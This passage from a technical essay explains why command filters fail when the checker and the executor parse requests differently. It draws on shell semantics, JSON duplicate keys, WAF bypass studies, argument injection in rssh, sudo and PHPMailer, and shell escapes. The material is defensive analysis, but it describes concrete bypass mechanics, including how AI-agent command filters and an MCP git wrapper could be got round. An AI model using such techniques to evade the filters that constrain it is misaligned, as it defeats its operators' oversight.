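A more recent CISA review, from August 2026, covers persistent flaws in general. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organizational culture and slow adoption of secure design more than technical difficulty. That is plausible for command injection, because the main fix has been known for decades and the Windows problem affects only a small part of the class. But Help Net Security notes that the review doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges by manufacturers have achieved so little.

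## When the checker and the executor read a request differently

Rust's first fix for batch files was incomplete because its library and Windows read some file names differently. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, define a parser differential as two or more parsers interpreting the same input in different ways. In a command filter, the relevant parsers are the checker's and the executor's.

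In a parser differential, the checker approves one reading of a request and the executor carries out another. The request may be well formed and contain exactly what its sender intended. Command injection, by contrast, needs only one interpreter. An attacker can combine the two flaws by using a differential to get an injected command past a filter. Escaping doesn't repair a differential, because it protects a value under one set of grammar rules and the checker and executor use different sets.

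In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues distinguish parser differentials from *insufficient recognition*, in which the checking code is too weak to confirm what a program assumes about its input. The phf routine that missed the newline is an example of insufficient recognition, and a careful review of that routine could have found the mistake. Differentials are harder to find this way because, as Ali and Smith observe, each component may appear free of bugs on its own. Separate tests of the checker and the executor can therefore both pass.

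The checker applies its rules to the action it reads in a request, but the effect depends on the action the executor carries out. Even with perfect rules, the filter is sound only if these two actions match closely enough on every request the checker approves. If they differ only on requests the checker refuses, at worst the filter blocks some legitimate work.

### The argument from language theory

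*Language-theoretic security* treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a grammar. The code that handles input is then a recogniser, which should accept the strings in the language and reject all others. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, apply this idea to systems built from several components. Their argument has four steps:

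1. Components exchange data as strings of bytes, which the receiving component has to parse.
2. If security depends on two components taking the same meaning from a string, their parsers must perform equivalent computations.
3. Once a language is expressive enough, equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of grammars.
4. Designers should therefore keep the languages that components exchange as simple as the task allows.

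The limit in the third step depends on the class of language. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a *regular* language, but such a language cannot include brackets nested to any depth. *Context-free* languages allow nesting, and their recognisers need a stack to track it. If a context-free language is *deterministic*, its recogniser never has to guess which rule applies. Languages in the top class need the full power of a general-purpose computer.

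A filter depends on containment, a slightly different property from equivalence. The filter is sound only if the executor reads every request the checker approves as a permitted action. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) note in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that containment is undecidable even for deterministic context-free grammars, although equivalence is decidable for them.

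| Both languages are | Are they equal? | Does one contain the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Recognisable only by a general-purpose computer | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The practical problem predates the theory. Sassaman and colleagues credit Ptacek and Newsham with showing in 1998 that an attacker could craft network traffic that a monitoring system and the receiving computer would reassemble into different sessions. They also describe work on the certificates that identify websites. Given one certificate with several names, a widely used library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two of the others, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

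Sassaman and colleagues partly blame Postel's advice to "be liberal in what you accept from others", which helped the early internet grow. A program that tolerates malformed messages can communicate with more programs, but programmers may choose different ways to interpret the same malformed message.

Most command filters fit the premise of two parsers, because the checker is usually a separate program from the executor. The undecidability result only rules out an algorithm that works for every pair of grammars. A designer has one particular pair, and someone may be able to prove that those two agree. Sassaman and colleagues go further than the theorem when they write that equivalence for complex protocols "cannot in practice be checked". Still, a designer without a proof has to rely on testing, which can find differences but cannot show that none remain.

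A filter also does not need full equivalence, since a checker can refuse any request without becoming unsound. But equivalence is also too weak, because it only requires two grammars to accept the same strings, and two parsers can accept the same string while extracting different values from it. Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the parse trees that different implementations produce.

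### Why shell text is hard to judge before it runs

A checker for shell commands needs a precise account of what the shell does. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) provides one in the form of a working shell called Smoosh. The POSIX standard spends 98 pages on the command language, but its shell-related parts still describe behaviour as "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times, so each shell's developers have to decide what happens in those cases.

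Greenberg and Blatt ran Smoosh and other shells through the official POSIX test suite, using the 418 tests that don't depend on language settings, and through 161 tests of their own:

| Shell | Failures in the POSIX suite (418 tests) | Failures in Greenberg and Blatt's suite (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 0 |
| bash | 4 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 42 |
| yash | 22 | 43 |
| ksh | 23 | 41 |
| mksh | 35 | 34 |
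| zsh | Could not run the suite | 52 |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Greenberg and Blatt wrote many of those tests for obscure features of the language and concede that some are too strict about the exact error code. But a hostile user has good reason to try obscure features. Bash also switches to a strict mode when started as /bin/sh. It failed four of the POSIX tests in that mode and eight without it. A checker that correctly identifies the shell as Bash may therefore still apply the wrong rules.

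In one of Greenberg and Blatt's examples, a loop calls a function that contains `break`, the instruction for leaving a loop. POSIX does not specify the result. Most shells continue to the next command in the function, but zsh and an older version of Bash end the loop, so that command never runs. A checker that models one behaviour would predict the wrong list of commands for a shell with the other.

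Even within a single shell, a checker can't always expand a command fully and then judge the result. Greenberg and Blatt describe expansion and execution as mutually recursive, since the shell may have to run a command to expand a word, and to run that command it has to expand the command's own words.

How a shell script splits into tokens can depend on what happens when it runs. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017), in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, explain that a shell reads part of a script, executes it and then reads more. The `alias` command, which defines a replacement for a word, can therefore change how the shell reads later lines. In their example, a script runs a program and defines an alias differently depending on whether the program succeeds. A later line is a loop under one definition and a syntax error under the other. No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary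 program will succeed, so none can split every shell script into tokens without running it. The `eval` command causes a similar problem because it assembles the text of a command while the script is running.

Bash's extensions to the standard add more cases. *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016), an article from the Oils shell project, discusses a line that stores a value in an array. Bash evaluates the text between the brackets as arithmetic if the array uses numbered positions, and treats it as a plain label if the array uses names. An earlier line can determine the array's type while the script runs.

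These proofs rely on scripts that change the shell's state before the difficult line. If a filter passes each line to a new shell with known settings, an earlier line cannot have defined an alias or declared an array, although one long line can still contain several steps. The full problem remains if the filter keeps one shell open for a whole session. It also affects the filters in AI agents such as OpenClaw and Codex, which examine or split a line's text before a shell reads it.

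Jeannerod and colleagues also measured how often the difficult features occur. They collected the scripts that the Debian operating system runs when it installs, upgrades or removes software, and wrote a parser that reads them without executing anything. The parser succeeded on 31,484 of 31,521 POSIX shell scripts, or 99.88%. `alias` appeared twice in the collection, both times outside any control structure, where it does not interfere with parsing. `eval` appeared in 30 files.

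*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) presents the parser of the same name. The parser's success rate counts the scripts it accepted, and Jeannerod and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance does not prove the resulting tree correct. In their 2018 talk *Parsing [S]hell*, Régis-Gianas and Treinen asked whether they trusted Morbig yet and answered "Of course NO!", though they aimed to make it easier to trust than its predecessors. The parser in dash is about 1,600 lines of handwritten C, and Bash adds about 5,000 lines to a generated parser. Morbig copies its grammar from the standard and needed only about 250 extra lines for the irregularities, but it is written in a more compact language and does not handle Bash's extensions.

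### JSON, URLs and paths

API requests often arrive as JSON, a text format that pairs names (keys) with values. Sassaman and colleagues praise it as close to their ideal for exchanging structured data, because its grammar handles nesting and little more. But a grammar that simple does not determine what a document means. Take this one:

`{"file": "april.txt", "file": "may.txt"}`

Many parsers accept a request that gives the same field twice, and some keep the first value while others keep the last. Suppose a request gives the filename as april.txt and then again as may.txt. If the checker keeps the first value and the executor keeps the last, the checker approves april.txt and the executor opens may.txt.

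Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) describes a critical flaw in the CouchDB database, which had two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript, that handled repeated keys differently. Users could create accounts but were not supposed to give themselves roles, such as administrator. If a new account's record listed its roles twice, CouchDB used the second list to decide whether to accept the record and the first to decide what the account could do afterwards. An ordinary user could therefore become an administrator and, with the help of another flaw, run shell commands on the server.

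CouchDB's developers changed the Erlang parser to keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser did. This closed the hole and was probably the least disruptive change for existing users. But it left two parsers in place, and they may still read other unusual inputs differently.

URLs cause similar disagreements, because a program has to divide one string into a host, a path and other parts. A checker might compare the host with an allowlist, and the library that then makes the connection might find a different host in the same string. Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, call confusion over URLs a perennial source of vulnerabilities in web services. Their tool generates URLs, gives each one to several Python parsers, and compares both whether the parsers accept it and what they output. Earlier tools of this type compared only acceptance, so they would have missed two parsers that accepted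 the same URL but found different hosts in it. Kallus and Smith report numerous bugs in popular parsers.

When the checker and the executor disagree about a path, it is usually over *normalisation*, the conversion of different spellings of a path into one. A path can contain a step back to the parent directory, and a URL can represent a character by a numeric code. Some systems also ignore repeated slashes or differences between capital and small letters. If a gateway allows any path that begins with `notes`, and the service behind it resolves parent steps, an allowed path can lead outside `notes`. If the gateway checks a path before anything decodes it, the check applies to characters that the service will later replace.

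### Firewalls that parse differently from the application

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that match known attacks. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested five such firewalls, from Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and the open-source project ModSecurity. They began with simple attacks that the firewalls' standard rules would block. A program then altered the structure of the request around each attack without changing the attack itself. The firewalls sat in front of small applications built with popular web frameworks. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the application's parser recovered the attack.

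The program tested 373,670 requests. After discarding alterations that contributed nothing, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart forms (a format for uploading files) and 299 in XML, another text format for structured data. They found bypasses for every firewall except Amazon's, and every framework was vulnerable to at least one.

The total counts firewall-framework combinations, so one parsing mistake can appear several times. Akhavani and colleagues used the firewalls' default settings. The vendors have since acknowledged the problems, and some have changed their products. Amazon's result suggests that a firewall can parse these formats well enough to resist this kind of testing, but it doesn't prove that no bypass exists.

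These firewalls work largely as denylists, and Akhavani and colleagues report that most of them let a malformed request through because they cannot parse it. The study did not count such a request as a bypass if no application could parse it either. Without that exclusion, more than half of the altered requests would have counted as bypasses.

### Checking one canonical form

A checker can convert each request into a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing it, before applying its rules. For a path, that means decoding any encoded characters and resolving `..` segments. The checker must then send the converted text to the executor. If it forwards the original instead, the executor can still read the request differently.

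Akhavani and colleagues built a converter of this kind for multipart forms. It parses each form strictly according to the published standards, keeps only the necessary parts, and writes a new request from them. It rejects forms that break the rules or use obsolete features. Of 63 sample bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted all the valid forms from three projects' test suites.

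The samples all came from bypasses the team already knew about. The team did not run its request generator against the converter, arguing that the firewall would have blocked anything outside the known set. That argument is weak because the known set contains only what several hours of testing found. The converter is also another parser, and the application may still parse its output differently or decode it a second time.

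A checker cannot convert shell text to a comparable canonical form in advance, because expansion depends on the state of the machine and sometimes on the output of other commands.

### Parsing once

A checker can avoid the second reading by parsing the request once and giving the parsed object to the executor. In Python, the difference for a command line looks like this:

```
# The shell parses the line again
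if allowed(parse(line)):
    subprocess.run(line, shell=True)

# The approved object is what runs
argv = parse(line)
if allowed(argv):
    subprocess.run(argv)
```

In the lower version, `parse` doesn't have to interpret the line as Bash would. If it splits the line in an unusual way, the user may get an unexpected result, but on a Unix-like system the program receives exactly the strings that the checker approved. This is much easier to maintain than agreement with a shell. It covers only the strings, because what a name refers to can still change after approval.

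A developer who wants to keep all the features of a shell would have to put the check inside the shell, after expansion and just before each program starts. Smoosh is a useful starting point because its calls to the operating system go through a replaceable layer. Greenberg and Blatt wrote one version of the layer that makes real calls and another that simulates them. The simulation can't run external programs, so it can't predict the result of a command substitution that depends on one. Smoosh is also slow. It took almost 13 minutes to run the POSIX tests that Bash finished in under three, though Greenberg and Blatt noticed no delay in interactive use.

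Components on different machines can't share a parsed object in memory, so the sender has to turn it back into text. If the sender generates that text from the parsed object, the text contains only what the sender's parser extracted. In the example with two file names, a parser that kept only april.txt would produce a request containing only april.txt. The receiver still has to parse the new text, but that text no longer contains the ambiguity.

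### Refusing what will not parse, and accepting less

If a checker must forward the original text, it can at least refuse anything it cannot parse. This is the principle of fail-safe defaults, and the firewalls that let malformed requests through did the opposite. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this principle to scripts bundled with add-ons for AI agents. Its analyser computes a set Ê(p) that contains all the true effects E(p) of a script p, and possibly others, then checks that all of Ê(p) lies within the capabilities that the add-on declares. If it cannot summarise a construct, it records the effect as "could be anything", so the script fails the check against any limited declaration.

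An analyser that overestimates in this way is sound even when its predictions are vague, provided that it models the language's rules correctly. However, it also rejects harmless scripts whose effects it cannot bound. Rejecting malformed input does not help when both parsers accept a document but interpret it differently, as happened in CouchDB. Preventing that would have required a stricter parsing rule, such as rejecting any object with a repeated key.

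A designer can go further and accept only a small part of the language, chosen so that every parser is likely to read it in the same way. Sassaman and colleagues recommend this for databases: define the safe subset of SQL that an application needs, and generate a parser for that subset. For the line-counting command, a grammar could be as small as this:

```
line   →  "wc -l" files
files  →  " " name  |  " " name files
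name   →  one or more lower-case letters, then ".txt"
```

This grammar allows only lines without quotation marks, variables, wildcards or separators. As long as nobody has redefined `wc`, the shells in Greenberg and Blatt's comparison should all split such a line at the spaces and start the same program. The language is also regular, which makes a proof easier. A standard algorithm can decide whether a regular language is contained in a deterministic context-free one, so the question remains decidable even if the set B is somewhat more complex than the set A.

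How much legitimate work a sublanguage excludes depends on which shell features its designer bans. In the Debian collection, banning `eval` would exclude 30 scripts (about 0.1%), banning pipes would exclude about 20%, and banning `if` would exclude about 86%. Jeannerod and colleagues avoid the problem with `alias` by accepting it only outside control structures, which excludes no scripts. More than half of the `for` loops run over lists written out in the script, so a checker could replace them with the individual commands. Package maintainers write these scripts in advance and follow a common policy, so the proportions may be quite different for commands that a person or an AI agent composes during a task.

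## Allowed commands with dangerous arguments

A checker and an executor can agree on every string in a command and the filter can still fail, because the program that receives the strings interprets them once more. In *argument injection* the intended program runs, but it reads a plain value as an option and does something else. No shell is needed. Suppose the web page that counts lines passes an argument vector straight to `wc`, and a visitor enters `-w` as the file name:

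```
argv[0]  wc
argv[1]  -l
argv[2]  -w
```

Nothing marks the third string as a file name, so `wc` treats it as an option to count words as well. With no file to open, it reads standard input. That is harmless, but other programs have options that overwrite files or run code. Shell escaping doesn't help, because a hyphen has no special meaning to a shell.

MITRE's *CWE-88* classifies argument injection as a type of command injection and describes two forms. A value containing a space can split into several arguments, or a single value can begin with a hyphen and be read as an option. MITRE rates passing arguments as an array as a highly effective fix, but this prevents only the first form. MITRE's example of the second is a program that allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name, and so accepts an option in place of a name.

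The flaw is old and still appears in its original form. One of the early cases on MITRE's list is a login program that took an option from a user name. *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (Josefsson, January 2026) announced the same mistake in telnetd, a server for remote logins. The server passed a client-supplied name to the login program, and a crafted name let the client in as root without authentication. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) recorded active exploitation within a week. GCVE's *CWE-88* page for this type of flaw listed 762 records in 2026, including some withdrawn duplicates.

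### rssh and its option filters

The best-documented attempt to filter options is rssh, a restricted shell that Derek Martin wrote for servers accessed over SSH. Administrators could make it a user's login shell to limit that user to a few file-transfer programs, at first scp and sftp. In *rssh frequently asked questions*, Martin refused requests to support more programs, saying the result would be "nearly impossible to keep secure". He later gave in and added rsync, which synchronises directories, and cvs, which manages versions of source code.

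This seemed to work for a while. By August 2010, according to its security page, the project had gone almost five years without a legitimate security report. Three followed in 2012. The first, in May, involved environment variables. Martin (2012) wrote in *rssh security announcement* that he had found no satisfactory easy fix and was no longer interested in maintaining the program.

The other two, in November, were flaws in the filter for rsync's options. Perez (2012), who wrote Debian's advisory, describes both:

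- rssh refused a dangerous option written in one form but let it through in another form that rsync also accepted. Debian's *CVE-2012-2252* page calls this an "incomplete blacklist vulnerability".
- A patch by Linux distributors let dangerous options through if they came after `--`, the marker by which many programs recognise the end of their options.

Distributors had patched rssh because newer versions of rsync used an option to specify the protocol, which the original rssh did not support. When Martin released the repaired version, he pointed out that anyone running the original rssh with a recent rsync could not use rsync at all. The distributors' patch restored rsync support but also introduced a security hole.

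In January 2019 researchers at ESnet found that rssh did not check scp's arguments on the server at all. A client could therefore supply an option that made scp load and execute code. Russ Allbery, who maintained Debian's package, wrote a repair (Allbery (2019), in *Verify scp command options*) that permitted only the options a server needs. He then revised the package four times in three weeks:

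| Date in 2019 | Change to the checks | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Allow only server-side scp options and a single argument; require rsync to run in server mode | The scp flaw, and a suspicion that rsync had a similar one |
| 2 February | Reject more rsync options; keep checking after `--` | Further flaws that Nick Cleaton had found |
| 10 February | Relax the scp check | It blocked users from copying several files at once |
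| 18 February | Accept two more scp option forms | It blocked clients built on libssh2, a common SSH library |

The January revision also fixed an older omission. When an administrator used rssh's option to confine a user to one part of the file system, rssh skipped its argument checks, so the 2012 fixes had never protected those users. Allbery had not noticed because he did not use the option, and another member of the mailing list pointed it out.

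The February flaws were subtler. rssh stopped checking for options at `--`, which normally means that everything after it is a plain value. But some rsync options take the next string as their value, even if that string is `--`. In that case, rsync kept reading options after rssh had stopped checking for them. This is a parser differential within the argument vector, because both programs received identical strings but parsed them differently, without a shell causing the mismatch.

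The other February flaw let a user who could upload a file to their home directory change what an approved command did. Debian's rsync used a library that read a configuration file from that directory, and the file could redefine a harmless option as a dangerous one. Allbery had missed the feature in rsync's long manual. His fix removed the environment variable that the library used to find the file, and he warned in SourceForge's *rssh-discuss Mailing List for rssh* that the fix would stop working if the library ever found the home directory another way.

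Allbery did not attempt a full repair for cvs. In his changelog of 28 January, he described the filtering of cvs options as "probably insufficient" and advised users not to consider it secure. He based this judgement on the number of things cvs can do, not on a known hole. Two years later he was still "fairly sure" that the cvs support was insecure, but had not tried to break it.

On 23 January, before most of these repairs, Martin (2019) wrote on the mailing list that people should consider rssh "insecurable" for serious security uses. Allbery planned to have rssh removed from the next Debian release.

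### Why the filter kept falling behind

An option filter, like a list of programs, can become unsound even if nobody edits it. Rsync's developers decide which options exist and what they do, and filter maintainers can only react to their changes. An allowlist blocks new options, which is safe until ordinary clients start to depend on one. Transfers then fail until someone widens the list, as distributors did for rsync. A configuration file can also change the meaning of an allowed option without a software update.

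Martin blamed the recurring flaws on this kind of change, in the operating system and OpenSSH as well as in the programs rssh was meant to control, and called the task "never finished". His explanation fits the rsync protocol change, but several of the flaws, such as overlooking the second form of an option and skipping the checks for confined users, were mistakes unrelated to new features. Neglect probably contributed too, since Martin had lost interest by 2012. A well-staffed project would presumably have made fewer mistakes, but it would still have had to re-read the manuals of half a dozen programs at every release.

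In November 2019 a user reported that the tighter checks had also broken a backup setup that had worked since 2012, because it needed an option that the new version refused. Allbery replied that he had been unable to convince himself the option was safe. The user could allow it again, but would then have to make sure that nobody could alter a certain configuration file and that several related options were harmless.

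### Wildcards across words in sudo

rssh had rules for particular programs built in. sudo instead lets an administrator write rules for any program's arguments, so the administrator has to know the options. Suppose ana may use `wc` with root's privileges on the text files in one directory:

```
ana ALL = /usr/bin/wc /srv/notes/*.txt
```

Sudo joins all the arguments into one string before comparing them with the rule, and the asterisk matches any characters in that string, including spaces and slashes. In a shell, it would match only part of a single file name. The rule therefore also allows a request with two file names, the second anywhere on the machine, as long as the whole string ends in `.txt`. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual warns that wildcards "match across word boundaries". In its example, a rule for reading a set of log files also permits reading the machine's password hashes.

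The joined string has lost the boundaries that the argument vector recorded. Since version 1.9.10, sudo has offered *regular expressions* as a remedy. These are patterns that can specify which characters may appear at each position:

```
ana ALL = /usr/bin/wc ^/srv/notes/[a-z]+[.]txt$
```

The `^` and `$` anchor the pattern to the start and end of the arguments, and `[a-z]+` matches one or more lowercase letters. The pattern does not match spaces, so the arguments cannot include a second file name.

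The administrator still has to choose which characters to allow, and the sudo project's own examples show that this choice matters. The manual's replacement for its log-file rule excludes white space but permits slashes and dots. If an administrator used that pattern after a directory name, it would accept paths that lead outside the directory. The project's article on the feature allows only letters and digits, which blocks such paths. However, this also blocks any log file with a dot in its name, including the older logs that the manual's rule was meant to allow.

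Another of the article's examples is meant to let a user change every password except root's. The wildcard version requires the account name to begin with a letter, digit or underscore, so that the first argument cannot be an option, and excludes root by an exact match. But on many systems the password program also accepts options after the account name. The wildcard matches a command with such an option, while the exclusion covers only the command without one, so the user can still alter root's account. A regular expression that matches only a single word closes this gap. If an administrator later adds the hyphen to that pattern, perhaps to allow account names that contain one, the pattern must still reject a hyphen as the first character, or the argument could again be an option.

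The article's author dislikes regular expressions because it is easy to write one that is hard to debug and that the person who wrote it can't understand the next day. For anything non-trivial, the manual recommends processing the arguments in a script outside sudo's configuration file.

### PHPMailer's two repairs

Users of rssh and sudo ask to run a command, but an attacker can also inject arguments through an ordinary form field, as with PHPMailer, a widely used PHP library for sending email from websites. Many sites used it for contact forms and set the visitor's address as the sender. PHPMailer added that address to a string of extra parameters for PHP's `mail()` function, which ran the server's mail program through a shell.

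PHPMailer did validate the address first, but the standard for email addresses allows white space in some positions, so a valid address could still split into several arguments. The mail program read some of these as options, which let an attacker write a file and run code on the server. Dawid Golunski reported this vulnerability, CVE-2016-10033, in December 2016. Whether such an address was dangerous depended on which mail program was installed. PHPMailer's *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities* explains that the known attack failed on servers running the Postfix mail system because Postfix's version of the mail program lacked one of the options involved.

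On 24 December the developers released a fix that escaped the address as a single shell argument, but `mail()` already escaped the finished command internally with a different function. The two rounds of escaping interfered with each other, so a crafted address could again break out into separate arguments. On 28 December the developer known as Solar Designer (2016) warned on a public mailing list that the fix might be incomplete. Golunski had by then found a way around it, according to SC Media's *Critical code execution flaw in PHPMailer took two patches to fix*, and a second fix followed the same day. Alpine Linux's *phpmailer* (2017) reproduces the official description of the new flaw, CVE-2016-10045, which attributes it to the incorrect fix for the first.

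The second fix replaced escaping with a check that rejects any sender address containing potentially unsafe characters. This excludes some addresses that the standard allows, but the maintainers considered it their only reliable option. They thought the proper fix was to change PHP's `mail()` function to take its extra parameters as an array or run the mail program without a shell. Website developers could avoid the problem more simply by sending from their own fixed address and putting the visitor's address in the reply-to field.

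The case is partly command injection because a shell split the address, and GCVE lists it under both command injection and argument injection. CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in July 2025, more than eight years after the fix.

### Marking the end of the options

The cheapest protection is for the calling program to put `--` before any outside value:

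```
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", name])
```

If `--` is placed before `name` and `name` is `-w`, `wc` looks for a file called "-w" instead of treating it as an option. Adding the marker takes a few keystrokes and blocks no legitimate input, but it works only with programs that support it and only for values that come after all the options. It could not have protected the sender address in PHPMailer, which was the value of an option.

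The `--` marker is much less useful to a checker that receives somebody else's command. In the Python line, the developer wrote everything before `--` and so knows that it is a marker. rssh had to determine this from the command, and got it wrong. After the February repair, rssh treated anything that resembled a forbidden option as a forbidden option, wherever it appeared. Allbery noted that users with file names starting with a hyphen could put `./` ("in this directory") in front of the name, so that the argument no longer starts with a hyphen.

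### A grammar for each program

A checker that accepts commands from others can instead parse the arguments as the program would. For the line-counting task a grammar might be:

```
call    →  "wc" option "--" file
option  →  "-l"  |  "-w"
file    →  one or more lower-case letters, then ".txt"
```

Each symbol in the grammar stands for one string in the argument vector, so spaces cause no confusion. The checker rejects everything the grammar does not generate, including options that don't exist yet.

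Real programs need far larger grammars, which must specify which options take a value, whether the value can be attached or must follow separately, and which short forms the program accepts. rsync comes with a script called rrsync that parses the whole command line and restricts transfers to one directory. According to Allbery, it apparently draws its list of options from rsync's source code. rsync's developers can therefore update the grammar in the same release that adds an option, which addresses the cause of rssh's trouble. Still, Allbery said only that rrsync "*might* be safe". He was more doubtful about rush, another restricted shell, which leaves administrators to write the rules themselves.

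### Allowing one exact command

An exact-match rule allows only one complete argument vector. In sudo, an administrator lists the arguments without wildcards, or uses an empty pair of quotation marks to allow none. SSH can run a fixed command whatever the client requests. Allbery suggested a fixed command to a user whose backup had broken, since the backup command probably never varied, and considered using one for his own backups.

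Exact matching is the easiest of these repairs to get right, because whoever writes the rule has to understand one command instead of a whole program. It has almost no downside for nightly jobs, but it's useless where the arguments have to vary, as they do for a visitor choosing a file. It also holds only the command's text constant. Allbery realised a few days later that a fixed rsync command would still be exploitable if the user could write to the home directory, because the configuration file there can redefine options.

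### Wrappers with typed parameters

Where arguments must vary, a developer can hide the program behind a small *wrapper* that accepts values and builds the argument vector itself:

```
def count_lines(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z]+\.txt", name):
        raise ValueError("not the name of a note")
    subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", "notes/" + name])
```

A caller cannot supply an option because the wrapper has no parameter for one. The pattern rejects a leading hyphen, which would be harmless anyway because the directory name comes before it. Unlike a grammar for a whole program, the wrapper needs to cover only what its callers use, so a new option in `wc` does not affect it.

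The protection depends on how narrow the types are. mcp-server-git is a wrapper that offers AI agents separate functions for operations in git, the version-control system. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) advisory describes how two of these functions passed their parameters to git unchecked. Each parameter was supposed to identify a version of the code, but git read some values as options that could overwrite files. The repair narrows the effective type from any string to an existing version by rejecting values that begin with a hyphen and then using git to check that the version exists.

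A wrapper can also replace the program entirely. In 2022 a programmer told the rssh mailing list that he had found no suitable restricted file server and had written his own in Python. It offered only the operations he chose to implement and ran at about a tenth of OpenSSH's speed. He thought supporting scp or rsync in the same way would probably take more work than it was worth.

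## Allowed programs that can run other programs

An exact-match rule fixes every string in the argument vector, but it doesn't limit what the program does after it starts. Suppose ana may edit one file with root's privileges:

```
ana ALL = /usr/bin/vi /srv/notes/april.txt
```

Ana's request matches the rule, so sudo starts the editor. Like many editors, `vi` can also open other files and start a shell, and here it would do both as root. She gives those instructions inside the editor, so they are not part of the request that sudo checked. The sudo manual calls this a *shell escape* and says it bypasses sudo's access control and logging.

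The checker has checked which program will run, but the harm comes from what that program does. In argument injection, the dangerous instruction is at least in the argument vector when the check happens. In a shell escape, the instruction arrives after the check, and it can come from a script or configuration file as easily as from a keyboard.

Extending the earlier notation, let i be everything the program reads after it starts. The effect of a request is then E(s, i), and approving s is sound only if E(s, i) ∈ P for every i that a user or attacker could supply. For `wc`, i is the contents of the files, and `wc` only counts them, whatever they are. For an interpreter, i can be any script, so approving the interpreter is sound only if the policy permits nearly everything the account can do. In that case, the filter adds very little protection.

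Many ordinary programs can run other programs. Text viewers and mail programs often let users start a shell. Build tools, which turn source code into finished programs, run commands listed in a project file, so anyone who can edit that file can choose what the tool runs. Administrative utilities can schedule jobs or run commands on other machines. These are intended features, and removing them would prevent people from doing the work they use the programs for.

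### Sudo's four approaches to shell escapes

The manual page from Arch Linux describes four approaches, called restrict, intercept, log and noexec.

*Restrict* means not giving users any program that can run arbitrary commands. The manual concedes that this is "often unworkable" because so many programs offer shell escapes. Many editors have a restricted mode that turns the feature off, but the manual prefers sudo's own editing command:

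```
ana ALL = sudoedit /srv/notes/april.txt
```

With this rule, sudo makes a temporary copy of the file and runs the editor on it under ana's account. When she finishes, sudo updates the original. Ana can still start a shell from the editor, but the shell has only her own permissions. This follows the principle of least privilege and doesn't require anyone to know what the editor can do. The manual warns against granting such a rule for files in a directory the user can write to, because the user could replace the file with a link to another one.

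*Intercept* applies sudo's rules again whenever the running program tries to start another. Sudo has two ways of doing this:

- It can load a library into the program that replaces the standard functions for starting programs. The replacements ask sudo for a decision before they go ahead. This fails for statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of those functions.
- On Linux, sudo can instead use the kernel's tracing facilities to stop the program at the execve system call. This also covers statically linked programs, but debuggers and other programs that need the same facilities cannot run. It also misses programs started through a related system call.

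Some programs do not work correctly under sudo's interception. Where it does work, it covers only the starting of new programs. It does not cover shell built-in commands, which run inside the shell, and sudo cannot stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files. A root shell under interception could therefore still overwrite a file by redirection. According to the manual, there is also a time-of-check to time-of-use gap between sudo's check and the start of the new program.

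Logging records what happens without preventing it. Sudo can save a command's output, or add a log entry each time the command starts another. These entries rely on the same mechanisms as interception, so they miss the same cases. If an administrator turns on both kinds of logging, each entry also marks where the new command began in the saved output, so a reviewer can replay the session from there.

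*Noexec* stops a program from starting any other program. On Linux, sudo does this with a kernel filter. On most other systems it uses a replacement library, which has the same weakness with statically linked programs. Noexec suits a text viewer, which can show a file without help from other programs, but it would make a build tool useless.

The manual says that restricting shell escapes is "not a panacea", because a program running as root can still change or overwrite files itself. In ana's case, `noexec` would block the shell but would not stop the editor from opening another file as root. `sudoedit` deals with both problems, but only because editing a file is a narrow enough task for sudo to separate from root's other powers.

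### AppLocker and App Control

The same problem has occurred on a larger scale in Windows. AppLocker, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 7, lets an organization specify by publisher, path or hash which programs and scripts its users may run.

Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* states that AppLocker doesn't control what an application does after it starts. An allowed application can even have Windows load another program without applying AppLocker's rules. Microsoft tells administrators to examine every application thoroughly before allowing it. This is difficult, since even the developers of rssh and its packages missed dangerous features in the few programs they supported.

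Scripts are harder to control because Windows starts the interpreter, which then runs the script. AppLocker can block a script only if the interpreter checks with AppLocker before running it and enforces the result. The interpreters for Windows batch files, PowerShell and two other Microsoft scripting languages do this. Others do not, so AppLocker cannot control Perl scripts or the macros in Office documents. It also cannot control programs in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, so an organization that needs to block them has to disable the whole subsystem.

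Microsoft's *AppLocker* now describes AppLocker as an extra layer of defence and "not considered a defensible Windows security feature". For robust protection, it recommends App Control for Business, formerly called Windows Defender Application Control. According to Microsoft's *App Control for Business and AppLocker Overview*, App Control was introduced with Windows 10 and designed as a security feature under the criteria of Microsoft's security response centre. App Control also restricts interpreters more than AppLocker does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control* notes that App Control policies block unapproved scripts and restrict PowerShell to a limited version of its language.

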